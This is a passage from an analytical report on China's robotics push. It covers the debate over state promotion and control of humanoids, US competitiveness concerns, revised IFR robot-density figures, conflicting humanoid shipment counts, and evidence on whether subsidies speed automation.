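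If all this is right, state support is producing machines, higher share prices and publicity, and the added risk to the public is still small. The conclusion about risk is an inference, however. Kynge and Ding are mainly concerned with commerce, and MERICS says that risk mitigation "has a long way to go". The inference is stronger for dangers that depend on autonomy or large numbers of robots than for a heavy robot under remote control, which can injure a bystander even if its AI is limited.

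The usual reply is to point to electric cars. According to MERICS, Chinese carmakers with state support first learned to build cheap vehicles, gradually became technologically competent, and are now ready to compete in the world market. Zhang (2026), writing in The Diplomat, accordingly sees the dancing robots on Chinese television as a signal of where the industry is going, not as "mere theater." *For the prospects of robotics, industry vitality speaks louder than skepticism* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Unitree's revenue, which rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to about 1.7 billion in 2025, and its profit of 288 million yuan. Those sales show that there is demand for the robots, but they do not answer Ding's objection, since the main customers are laboratories and data sites.

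Liu's point about software is a better reply. If a capable model appears, makers could send it to thousands of robots they have already sold, provided the robots' hands and sensors are good enough. Regulators could then infer little from the clumsiness of today's robots about how much warning they will get.

### A state that directs an industry can also pace it

Chinese officials and scholars often present promotion and control as parts of the same task. Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, for example, said that aligning policy "ensures that technological development is linked to application scenarios". Cheng (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily article *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China*, lists standards, funding and pilot programmes among the parts of this approach and contrasts it with a less coordinated one abroad.

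On this view, a state that pays for robots also has a say in where they go, so it can try them in a few places before it allows many, as the industry ministry promises in its slogan for the June campaign. The state can also use standards to delay mass production until makers meet the requirements. The ministry has set up a standardisation committee for humanoids, which in February 2026 released a national standard system with priorities in six areas.

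Officials can also discourage investment that they think is outpacing demand. In November 2025, Li Chao, the spokesperson for the state planning commission, said that "speed" and "bubble" need "grasping and balance", as translated in AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025). In August 2026, she urged local governments to build on their own strengths instead of following trends, according to Yunnie Cheng's *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market* (2026).

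Ethical principles are meant to guide the effort. MERICS traces the phrase "human-machine harmony" (人机和谐) to China's early principles for AI governance. A text that the planning commission published in August 2025 invites citizens to think of AI in the workplace as "empowerment" instead of "substitution".

Scholars who favour the programme often say openly that it has far to go. Cheng reports in China Daily that Ding Han, an academician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said humanoid robots "are not yet ready for widespread application" and named safety and standardised platforms among the unsolved problems. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two Chinese universities published a roadmap in September 2025 for making embodied AI safe and trustworthy. On this view, caution is compatible with ambitious targets because the authorities that set the targets can also delay deployment until the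 machines are ready.

This view has some merit, because a ministry that selects the trial sites can attach conditions to them, whereas a government that leaves robots to the market would usually need new legislation to impose similar conditions.

Critics reply that the Chinese state has these controls but uses them mainly for other purposes. The planners warn about wasted money and surplus production, and Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the November statement a rare official expression of concern. MERICS finds that work on capabilities is "vastly outpacing safety research" and presents the roadmap as an attempt to fill the gap. Liu objects that the 2026 standard system does not itself require anyone to report regularly on deployment or its effects on workers.

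Incentives are a problem too. The industry ministry both promotes robots and oversees the committee that writes their standards. A local state company that is at once investor, customer and partner would lose money if its own trial found the robot unsafe. Separately, a factory manager cannot use a principle like human-machine harmony to decide when to take a robot off the line.

### The danger of falling behind

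In Washington, the main worry is that Chinese promotion will succeed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours active technology policy, argues in *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* that robots increasingly determine how competitive a country's factories are, and that the same advances serve defence. According to ITIF, China supports its robot makers with at least $6 billion in subsidies, as well as tax incentives and a state-backed venture fund. The United States has no comparable strategy, and ITIF argues that without one, American car plants, warehouses and armed forces could come to depend on Chinese robots.

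ITIF concedes that most Chinese robot makers are followers that compete on price. It also considers them weaker in software, which it estimates makes up roughly 80% of a robot's value. It still thinks they will probably reach the leading edge eventually, as Chinese firms did in batteries and solar panels.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made a similar argument to the House subcommittee he chairs. In a statement published by the House Science Committee, he said that the Chinese Communist Party had invested billions in an "aggressive strategy to dominate the global market" and that the United States "must act decisively". He wants a national commission to assess American competitiveness and recommend policies. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told the subcommittee that America may be winning the race to build the brains but is "losing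 the race to build and deploy the bodies", according to Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China’s robotics advances* (2026). Stevens (2026), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, shared the concern in *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on Robotics* and praised the car workers' union for negotiating terms of adoption that protected workers and raised wages.

The most detailed version came from Evan Beard, the head of Standard Bots, a robot maker in New York State. In *Testimony of Evan Beard*, Beard (2026) responds to the objection that governments should leave the matter to the market. He argues that other governments have already distorted that market, so staying out would be "unilateral disarmament" by the United States. Chinese suppliers of motors, gears and other components are rumoured to operate on margins of 4%, he says, and no American investor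 would fund a competitor at margins that low. He expects a repeat of the 2010s, when subsidised Chinese solar panels wiped out much of the American industry.

Beard adds a security argument. A robot that runs on AI needs cameras and often a network connection, so it can observe what a factory makes, and he thinks it would not be hard to hide a "kill switch" that shuts the factory down remotely. He cites no case of anyone finding such a switch in a robot. His company would gain from much of what he recommends, including tax credits for buyers, government purchase guarantees and a ban on Chinese robots in sensitive plants.

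Some of the claims on this side need care. ITIF writes that the United States has no domestic foundry producing industrial robots, which is hard to reconcile with Beard's description of Standard Bots as "America's largest industrial robot manufacturer". Beard says that Chinese robots do not yet dominate American imports, compared with Japanese and European ones. For finished robots, the dependence he fears is therefore mostly in the future, though he says most imported components already come from a single strategic competitor. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also lists growing reliance on Chinese robots overseas among the implications of China's rise.

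Opponents dispute both the diagnosis and the remedy. Ding argues that China is poor at spreading AI through its economy and calls the American restrictions on foreign robots counterproductive. MERICS shows that dependence is mutual, since most major Chinese developers use products from the American chip company Nvidia, and German and Japanese firms supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning. Beard accepts part of this point, because he would still let Chinese firms make components in the United States through joint ventures.

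ITIF's case rests largely on ordinary industrial robots, which already work, so the sceptics' doubts about humanoids weaken it less than one might expect. Liu's concern is harder for ITIF's supporters to answer. A government that believes it is losing a race has a reason to postpone any rule that might slow its own companies.

### Where the views part

Five questions divide these positions:

- **Does policy change the pace?** Chinese ministries and ITIF both need state support to make a large difference, the ministries because they claim to control the speed and ITIF because it wants Washington to respond in kind. If subsidies mostly pay for robots that companies would have bought anyway, or for robots that sit idle, both cases weaken. Liu's does not depend on the answer, because deployment could outrun oversight with or without subsidies.
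- **Does factory automation lead to autonomy?** The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Beijing's strategy as a bet that AI dominance will come from machines that act on their own in the physical world, with China combining its strengths in software and robot hardware. MERICS agrees that factories and the electric car supply chain give China an advantage, but finds it behind in the underlying models. If experience with fixed arms transfers poorly, China could lead in manufacturing for years without leading in autonomous machines.
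- **Do rules keep up?** Liu and the Chinese ministries disagree most directly here. The answer depends on whether binding requirements and usable information arrive before robots are common in a workplace, and whether officials stop trials that go badly.
- **Do job losses brake deployment or drive it?** A shrinking workforce gives China a reason to automate, while high youth unemployment and a weak safety net give it a reason for caution. MERICS thinks the government sees the risk and is pressing ahead. Beard argues that American manufacturers lose jobs by failing to adopt robots, so on his account fear of unemployment should speed deployment up.
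- **Does rivalry rule out agreement?** If leadership in robotics is the "strategic imperative" that ITIF calls it, neither government will readily accept limits that might cost it the lead. A narrower agreement could still serve both, for instance on reporting accidents or on inspecting robots for hidden remote controls, if each side thought that it would lose little by keeping to it.

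## How many robots China has, and what the density figures mean

Those who fear China's lead in robots and those who doubt it both cite counts of machines. The counts of factory robots are fairly good. Robot density is less reliable, and until the IFR changed its calculation in April 2026, it made China look about three times as automated as it was. For humanoids, the highest count for the first half of 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest, and nobody counts how many are at work.

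### Factory robots in 2025

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,000, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Installations in the European Union fell 11%, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

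Three industries bought most of China's new robots. Electronics makers installed 96,400, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was 38% more than in 2024 for car makers and 44% more for metal and machinery firms. Smaller markets swing a lot from year to year. Food and drink installations fell 37% after rising 86% in 2024, and textile installations fell 92%.

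Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots, or 55%, down from 57% in 2024 and below the 70% target in the roadmap for Made in China 2025. Their sales rose 15%, while foreign suppliers' sales rose 27%. If Chinese brands kept the 85% share of the metal and machinery market they held in 2024, that industry alone accounts for about four fifths of their additional sales.

Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits China's success in modernising its industry to the national robotics strategy it began ten years ago. She is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, which makes robots, as do many other IFR members, and robot makers gain when governments adopt such strategies. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by another 5% to 10% a year until 2029, which would bring annual installations to between 430,000 and 520,000.

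MERICS gives a much higher figure for China in 2025, 556,000 industrial robots. This is probably a production figure, which would include robots for export and may use a broader definition. It can't be the year's installations, and it is far too low for the operational stock, the estimated number of robots in use. China's production and installation figures for 2020 differ in the same way.

The IFR estimates that China had about 2 million robots at the end of 2024, 4.5 times as many as Japan. Adding the robots installed in 2025 and subtracting some retired ones gives about 2.3 million, nearly half of the world's 5 million.

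### How the density figure went wrong

The IFR calculates density by dividing its estimate of the number of robots, which is based on suppliers' figures, by the number of manufacturing workers in labour statistics. The count of workers for China was far too low, which made the density too high but did not affect the number of robots.

In 2022, the IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* reported that China had reached 322 robots per 10,000 workers. In 2024, the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* gave a figure of 470 for 2023 and ranked China third in the world. Takayuki Ito, then the federation's president, found the result more impressive because of China's "huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people".

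For a country that makes so much of the world's goods, 37 million is a suspiciously low number. Amelia Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, worked out what had probably happened:

1. She divided the stock of 1.76 million robots by the density of 470 and multiplied by 10,000, which gives a workforce of about 37 million. Ito's remark confirms the figure.
2. She did the same for the United States and Japan. The results, 12.9 million and 10.1 million, were close to official employment figures, so the problem seemed specific to China.
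3. She looked for a Chinese statistic of about the right size and found one in the statistical yearbook. "Urban non-private units" had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. The category is left over from the planned economy and excludes private companies and rural ones.
4. She compared this with the national economic census for 2023, which counted 105 million manufacturing employees at all types of employer and another 18 million self-employed people.
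5. Dividing the robots by the 105 million employees gave a density of 167.

The match in step 3 is not exact, since 35.8 million workers would give a density of about 490. But the basic objection holds whichever table the IFR used, because its robot count included private companies while its worker count apparently left out most of their employees.

In April 2026 the IFR published a new figure of 166 for 2024, citing "updated labor market data" from China's statistics bureau. China now ranked 22nd. Michael added a note to her article saying the new estimate was very similar to hers.

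The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two figures are for different years. The IFR reported growth of 17% in 2024, so its new method gives about 142 for 2023, the year for which Michael calculated 167. The IFR's density of 166 with a stock of 2 million robots also implies roughly 120 million workers, well above the 105 million she used. The IFR therefore seems to have included the self-employed, who bring the census total to 123 million. Its calculation has about 14% more robots and about 15% more workers than Michael's, and the differences cancel out.

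There is a case for counting the self-employed, since they make things too, and a case for leaving them out, since someone with a small workshop is unlikely to buy a welding robot. The American figure that Michael checked matches a payroll survey, which excludes the self-employed, so 105 million workers is the better number for comparing China with the United States. It would give China a density of about 190 for 2024, against 307 for the United States. China is well behind whether or not the self-employed are counted.

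### What remains of the older claims

The IFR published its latest densities, for 2025, on 12 November 2026. China has a density of 193 and has climbed to 19th place, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The table shows the figures the IFR published for each year. The first column uses China's old worker count, and the other two use the new one.

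| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| European Union | 219 | 231 | 240 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| Asia | 182 | 131 | 144 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

China has not overtaken Germany, Japan or the United States on the new measure. Michael links to eight publications that repeated the old comparison, which uses a number its publisher has since abandoned.

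The change also lowered the world and Asian averages, because China has so many of the robots and workers. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave 162 for the world and 182 for Asia, and both figures fell sharply in the next column. The IFR (2026) describes 152 as a new peak, which is true only if one disregards the 162.

Some other input to the density figures probably changed between the two releases, because the world average rose 15% between 2024 and 2025 while Asia's rose only 10%, the European Union's 4%, and the world's stock of robots 9%. South Korea's density fell 13% in a year when it installed almost as many robots as before, which also looks more like a new worker count than a loss of machines. Small changes from one release to the next are best ignored.

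Whether China's own targets still work after the change of denominator depends on how officials worded them. The plan to double robot density between 2020 and 2025 meant reaching 492 on the old measure. That number is no longer a fair test, since reaching it on the revised measure would mean overtaking Germany. The goal of doubling still works fairly well, however, because it is a ratio. According to Evertiq, density rose 147% in the five years to 2025, which puts the revised figure for 2020 at about 78. China passed double that figure, 156, in 2024, a year early.

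The earlier target was a fixed level, more than 150 by 2020, and on the new measure China did not pass 150 until 2024. It seems unfair to call this a failure. The old measure stood at 49 in 2015, according to IFR's *Robot Density nearly Doubled globally*, so the target required roughly a tripling, and density rose fivefold.

The wrong worker count distorted the level of robot density far more than its growth. Between 2020 and 2023, density rose 91% on the old measure and about 82% on the new one.

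### The pace per worker

Dividing the number of robots installed each year, rather than the total stock, by the manufacturing workforce gives a rough measure of how fast a country is automating. China installed about 30 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, or 34 if the workforce excludes the self-employed. The American rate was also about 30, based on the workforce figure that Michael derived for the United States. Japan's was about 36.

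China's large lead in new robots is therefore mostly a result of its size. Its density is still rising faster than that of the United States, by 27 in the past year compared with 16, probably because more of the new American robots replace old ones. China also installs about as many robots per worker as the United States, even though its lower wages mean that each robot saves its owner less money. Policy may be part of the reason, but cheaper robots or a different mix of industries could also explain it.

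A national average also doesn't show where the robots are. A Chinese car plant could be as automated as a German one while thousands of small workshops have no robots. The IFR can calculate density for single industries, which would better show how Chinese factories compare with their direct competitors.

### Humanoids made and shipped

For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed, more than 80% of them in China, or at least 12,800 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Chinese state media have put shipments by Chinese makers at 14,400 and at about 17,000.

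The counts for 2026 are further apart:

| Period | Source of the count | What it covers | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | 19,100 |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide | over 22,000 |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | Shipments worldwide | nearly 25,000 |
| January to June 2026 | Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
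| Up to the end of June 2026 | Industry ministry (MIIT) | Production in China | over 40,000 |
| January to September 2026 | Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide | over 38,000 |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the IDC figure, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the alliance's. Part of the difference must come from definitions, since no settled definition separates a humanoid from a wheeled robot with two arms, or a small humanoid from a toy.

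But disagreement about individual companies' output may be a bigger problem than definitions. Smart Analytics Global credits Agibot with 8,400 robots and Unitree with 5,900, according to TechNode (2026). *人形机器人，进入淘汰赛* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet 海克财经, gives Counterpoint's figures for the same companies as 9,700 and 7,000. These two makers account for about 2,400 of the 2,900 robots that separate the totals. Estimates for 2025 also differ. CGTN (2026) reported in January 2026 that Omdia's figure for Unitree was 4,200, whereas 海克财经 gives about 5,500. Since analysts disagree about the output of the industry's two best-known companies, their totals for more than a hundred others deserve little confidence.

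*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026), on the state news site China.org.cn, reports the ministry's figure. Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said at a press conference on 19 October that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models and produced over 40,000 units by the end of June. He more likely meant all production to date, as with the 400 models, than production in the first half of 2026 alone, which would be nearly twice the shipments Counterpoint estimates for that period. Shipments of 14,400 to 17,000 in 2025 and about 21,000 in the first half of 2026 add up to between 35,000 and 38,000. Earlier production and unsold robots could make up the rest.

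Wei also expected production to pass 100,000 this year, which is harder to reconcile with shipments. Counterpoint put third-quarter shipments at just over 16,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). To reach 100,000, makers would have to produce about 44,000 robots in the last quarter if the figure is a running total, or about 60,000 if it is for 2026 alone. For the whole year, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected just over 50,000 shipments and Smart Analytics Global nearly 60,000.

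So either many robots will be in warehouses at the end of the year, or the ministry's count includes machines that the research firms leave out. The broker Haitong International also forecasts 100,000 for 2026, but for "AI robots". Its figure for 2025, about 20,000, is higher than any of the humanoid counts for that year.

Forecasts in this industry have also been too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese humanoid sales of around 28,000 in 2026, but according to Counterpoint's figures, makers passed that number well before October.

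### How many are at work, and where

Most of the robots stay in China. TechRepublic reports a Smart Analytics Global estimate that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand in the first half of 2026, which leaves fewer than 3,000 robots for the rest of the world.

The same firm estimates that over 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial users, which would mean about 13,400 robots in six months. That is an upper limit on how many of them could be in regular use at such sites, and probably a generous one, because "commercial" is a broad category. Counterpoint attributes the recent growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places. A humanoid that greets theme park visitors every day is in regular use, but it is little evidence of whether humanoids can take over factory work.

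Sales by individual makers suggest that few humanoids work in factories. Unitree, with almost a third of the market, earned more than 90% of its humanoid revenue in 2025 from research institutes, universities and technology companies, 海克财经 reports. UBTech concentrates on factories and has robots on production lines at BYD, Geely, Mercedes-Benz and Foxconn. It delivered 1,079 humanoids in 2025 and about 1,000 in the first half of 2026. Agibot, the largest maker, is the hardest to classify because its robots go to hotels and entertainment venues as well as to factories and warehouses.

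Wei said that under the government's real-world training campaign, embodied AI products "are being tested and deployed" in more than 300 priority scenarios, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes. He did not say how many had got past testing. If each scenario had ten robots, as in the ministry's worked example, the total would be about 3,000, and some would not be humanoids.

A reasonable guess from this evidence is that the number of humanoids doing steady industrial work in China in late 2026 is in the low thousands. The number could be much lower if most of UBTech's customers are still running trials. By comparison, Chinese factories install nearly a thousand ordinary industrial robots every day.

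## Whether subsidies and targets make firms automate sooner

China installs about as many robots per manufacturing worker as the United States, although its wages are lower. State support may be the reason, but Chinese firms also had commercial reasons to buy robots. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) report in *The Rise of Robots in China* that real manufacturing wages grew by nearly 10% a year between 2005 and 2016. The working-age population began to shrink in 2015, the year the government launched Made in China 2025, so researchers can't use national figures to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of scarcer labour. Robot sales had already risen from 15,000 in 2010 to 57,000 in 2014.

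A subsidy may pay for a robot that the firm would have bought that year anyway. It may also bring forward a purchase that the firm had planned for later, or cause one that it would never have made. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know what the firm would have done without the money. Nobody can observe that, so the studies compare countries, firms or cities instead.

### How much ageing explains

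Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared how fast countries' workforces aged between 1993 and 2014, using the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 26 to 55, who do most of the factory work robots can take over. In countries where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, industry added 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, against an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounted for nearly 40% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. The share is 35% in the published version, which covers 60 countries, according to MIT News' *Study: As a population gets older, automation accelerates*.

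Two checks make it plausible that ageing causes automation. Workers move to countries with growing industries, which might distort the result, so the two economists also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier and got similar estimates. They found no comparable link between ageing and machines that don't replace labour, such as manual machine tools.

The size of aging's effect on robot adoption is less certain than its direction. In the 2018 version of the paper, giving the United States Germany's demographic trends would close 25% of the gap in robots between the two countries. MIT News reports that in the later version, Germany's older population accounts for 80% of the gap.

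Ageing is a serious rival to the policy explanation, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation to other causes, which could include subsidies. Part of the ageing effect may also be a policy effect, because a government facing a labour shortage may respond by subsidising robots.

### What Chinese firms reported

In 2016, Cheng and colleagues surveyed manufacturers in Guangdong, on the coast, and Hubei, in the interior, and got answers from 1,115 of the 1,326 eligible firms. In 2015, 8.6% of these firms had used robots. Of those robot users, 15% (about 14 of 96) had received a subsidy specifically for robots, so most of the early adopters bought robots without one.

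Labour costs and staff turnover were more clearly linked to robot use. Among firms of similar size in the same industry and province, those with wages one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to use robots, and those where more workers quit were 2.7 points more likely. State-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to use them.

One result does suggest political influence. After controlling for all the other factors, firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots, a large difference compared with the average of 8.6%. These firms did not spend significantly more on other machinery. Party members may have had better access to public money or been keener to follow official priorities.

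The researchers call this evidence descriptive. Firms may pay higher wages because their robots need skilled operators, rather than buy robots because wages are high. The survey was also too early to show the subsidies' effects, since few cities had introduced any by 2015.

### Cities that introduced subsidies at different times

The most direct study of robot subsidies uses the dates when cities adopted them. Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, searched a legal database and found 244 municipal policies that paid manufacturers to buy or lease industrial robots. Two cities had such a policy in 2014, and 93 had one by 2023. The average subsidy was 17.5% of the price.

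Ma compared each group of cities that introduced subsidies in the same year with a weighted average of cities that had none, choosing the weights so that the two followed the same path before the policy began. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. By this estimate, the subsidies raised robot patent applications by 13.6% and the number of new robot makers by 29.5%, while patents in general did not change significantly.

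Neither figure measures robots bought, because China publishes no city-level count of robots in use. Ma uses the terms of the subsidies to infer that demand rose. Of the policies, 43% covered only locally made robots and another 28% paid more for them, so extra demand should show up among local makers. That is reasonable, but a robot company might also register in a subsidising city instead of a neighbouring one, which would raise the estimate without adding companies or working robots in China overall.

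In *Discussion of “How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?”* (2025), a comment on a later version by Hu and Ma, Dan Su of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing pointed out a more basic problem: the gap between early and late adopters was already widening before 2014. If cities with fast-growing robot industries introduced subsidies first, some of the later growth would have happened anyway. Ma acknowledges that richer cities with more industry moved earlier, and used artificial comparison cities partly for that reason. These comparisons help, but they can't correct for a boom that local officials expected and that wasn't visible in the earlier data.

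The only estimate of the effect on purchases themselves comes from a simulation, Ma's model of the Chinese economy, in which a 20% subsidy raises demand for industrial robots by 65%. The number of robots in China roughly tripled between 2017 and 2022, or grew about 25% a year, and at that pace a 65% increase takes a little over two years. If the model were right and the increase applied to robots in use, a subsidy of this size would put manufacturers about two years ahead of where they would otherwise be. But the 65% depends on the model's assumptions about how firms respond to prices, and Su notes that most of the model's parameters come from earlier literature.

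The model also implies that more automation can make the economy less efficient. Large firms that borrow cheaply take most advantage of the subsidy, while small ones fall further behind, so output rises by 1.2% but productivity falls by 2.4%. In the model, society gains from subsidies of up to 10% and loses from those above 20%. By contrast, Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Gains from targeting government subsidies and firm performance in China*, found that China's subsidy for imported machinery and other capital goods raised investment most among firms that were short of credit. This makes it more believable that equipment subsidies change what firms buy, though the study covers imported equipment in general rather than robots specifically.

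### What Made in China 2025 did for its firms

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, followed 1,657 listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2018. They treated the 718 firms that mentioned the programme in their annual reports as beneficiaries, and compared how these firms and the others changed. Beneficiaries received about 20% more in innovation subsidies and raised research spending by 0.45% of sales, against an average of 3.9%, but showed no significant gain in productivity or profit. Their sales per employee fell by an estimated 2.6%, with a margin of error that allows a gain of at most about 1%.

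The study does not measure robots, and the programme covered ten industries, from shipping to medicines. It is still relevant because a large amount of extra automation should have raised sales per employee, although four years at most may be too short for that effect to appear. SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a Stanford centre's summary of the published version, reports that the comparison firms received just as much in total subsidies. The study therefore tests what the programme added to the usual support, and provides little evidence about what would happen if all support stopped.

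Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied subsidies more broadly and found that equipment-upgrading subsidies did not raise firms' productivity growth either. Firms may have bought machines they would have bought anyway, or extra ones that did them little good. Productivity figures can't distinguish between these two cases, though the difference would matter to a government that wants more robots.

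Demand for ordinary industrial robots most likely came mainly from wages and ageing, with local subsidies bringing some purchases forward. A typical subsidy may have brought purchases forward by up to two years, but the effect could be close to zero.

### When a humanoid pays for itself

Industrial arms had a business case before the subsidies came. For humanoids, a subsidy may have to create one. The broker's threshold of 160,000 yuan that MERICS cites covers one case, a robot that replaces one worker at 80,000 yuan a year and pays for itself in two years. More generally, the most a buyer can pay, after any subsidy, is:

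*annual cost of a worker × payback period in years × robot's speed relative to a person × shifts per day*

The table starts from 300,000 yuan, the bottom of the price range that MERICS gives for industrial humanoids, and applies a 30% subsidy, the top of the usual range.

| Price (yuan) | Subsidy | Speed | Shifts | Cost to buyer | Saving per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | none | human | 1 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 3.8 years |
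| 300,000 | 30% | human | 1 | 210,000 | 80,000 | 2.6 years |
| 300,000 | 30% | half | 1 | 210,000 | 40,000 | 5.3 years |
| 300,000 | 30% | half | 2 | 210,000 | 80,000 | 2.6 years |
| 300,000 | 30% | human | 2 | 210,000 | 160,000 | 1.3 years |
| 234,000 | 30% | half | 2 | 163,800 | 80,000 | 2.0 years |
| 89,900 | none | half | 1 | 89,900 | 40,000 | 2.2 years |
| 89,900 | 30% | half | 1 | 62,930 | 40,000 | 1.6 years |

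Even with a generous subsidy, a 300,000-yuan robot does not break even on a single shift. At half human speed, its subsidised price is more than twice the break-even price of 80,000 yuan. A second shift doubles the saving, provided that the factory runs one and would otherwise pay another worker for it. With the subsidy and two shifts, the robot breaks even at about two thirds of human speed.

The last three rows use lower prices. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026) reports a forecast by GGII, a Chinese market research firm, that the average humanoid taller than 1.6 metres will cost 234,000 yuan in 2027, down from 268,000 in 2026. The 89,900 yuan figure is the starting price of the T1, an industrial humanoid from the Chinese maker Astribot, in China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). At that price a subsidy can decide whether a firm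 automates, because it moves a half-speed robot from just above the two-year limit to well below it. This assumes that a machine this cheap can do a factory job at half speed, which may not be true.

All these figures leave out the cost of maintenance, electricity, installation and the people who step in when the robot fails. If these costs came to 20,000 yuan a year, the net saving from the half-speed robot on one shift would halve and its payback period would double to more than ten years.

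The forecast price cut also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a subsidy leads firms to buy. If prices fall 13% a year, they would take between two and three years to drop by 30%, so a 30% subsidy brings a purchase forward by about that long if price is the only obstacle, but not at all if the robot can't do the job.

### More robots than customers

Support for robot makers could matter more than discounts for buyers, because it lets companies expand and cut prices before they have many customers. China Daily reports that Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Each drop is larger than the discount a buyer would get from a 30% subsidy, although smaller and simpler models probably account for part of it. A consultant quoted in the article attributes the lower prices to larger production runs and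 cheaper domestic parts.

Others see a price war among too many companies. China's planning agency counted about 150 humanoid makers in the country in November 2025. It warned at the time that overcrowding could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research, according to MERICS. If Counterpoint's estimates for the first half of 2026 are right, the makers other than Agibot and Unitree, the two largest, shipped an average of about 40 robots each in that period.

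China's top economic planner repeated its call for robot makers to avoid herd mentality in August 2026, even though the robot industry's revenue was 24.5% higher in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025 (Yicai Global, *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality*, 2026). In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Li (2026) described the problem for humanoids in a subtitle: "Mass production outruns proven demand".

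GGII's figures support that description. Its general manager, Zheng Liyang, told a conference in November 2026 that Chinese humanoid shipments would probably pass 50,000 for the year, short of the 60,000 the industry had expected in January, because customers were putting the robots to work more slowly than planned. Investors put 81.8 billion yuan into Chinese humanoid makers in the first nine months of the year, about eight times the roughly 10 billion yuan that the full year's shipments would be worth.

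Zheng expects the first major shakeout in 2027, with more than 15% of the 150 companies (at least 23) closing or selling themselves within three years. That would be mild for an industry in which most companies sell so little.

Unitree's shares rose 460% after its August 2026 listing, which shows how much of the enthusiasm for robots comes from investors. That enthusiasm helps robot companies raise money and expand, but it is not evidence that factories want the robots. The Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* reports that Unitree also received 76 million yuan in tax breaks and 32 million in direct public support in the first nine months of 2025. Together these equal more than a third of its profit for the whole year. Some of the tax breaks are open to technology companies in general, so not all of this support comes from robot policy.

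Private investors may have overbuilt without any government encouragement, as they have in many new industries. But local government money has attracted too many robot makers in China before. Li and Chen (2016), in *Chinese robotics makers feast on government subsidies*, described a two-year "robot-building frenzy" in which local governments' payments raised some companies' profits by as much as 60%. Cheng and colleagues, citing a press report, say subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of four listed robot makers in 2016.

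### The electric car precedent

Defenders of the policy reply that electric cars also went through overcapacity and a price war before the surviving makers became strong exporters. They argue that overcapacity is an expensive but effective way to find out which companies are good. The aftermath of the 2016 robot frenzy offers some support, as annual robot installations in China rose from about 97,000 that year to 290,000 in 2022, and Chinese brands later took more than half of the home market.

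The comparison between humanoids and electric cars is strongest on cost, because they use many of the same batteries, motors and sensors, and large production runs make both cheaper in much the same way. It is weaker on usefulness. An early electric car might have had a short range and a high price, but it could carry its owner to work, and hundreds of millions of people already wanted a car. A humanoid that works at half speed has to compete with a person who is faster and doesn't need debugging, and often with an ordinary robot arm. Overcapacity lowers the price of humanoids but doesn't improve them unless the extra machines go to places where they produce useful training data.

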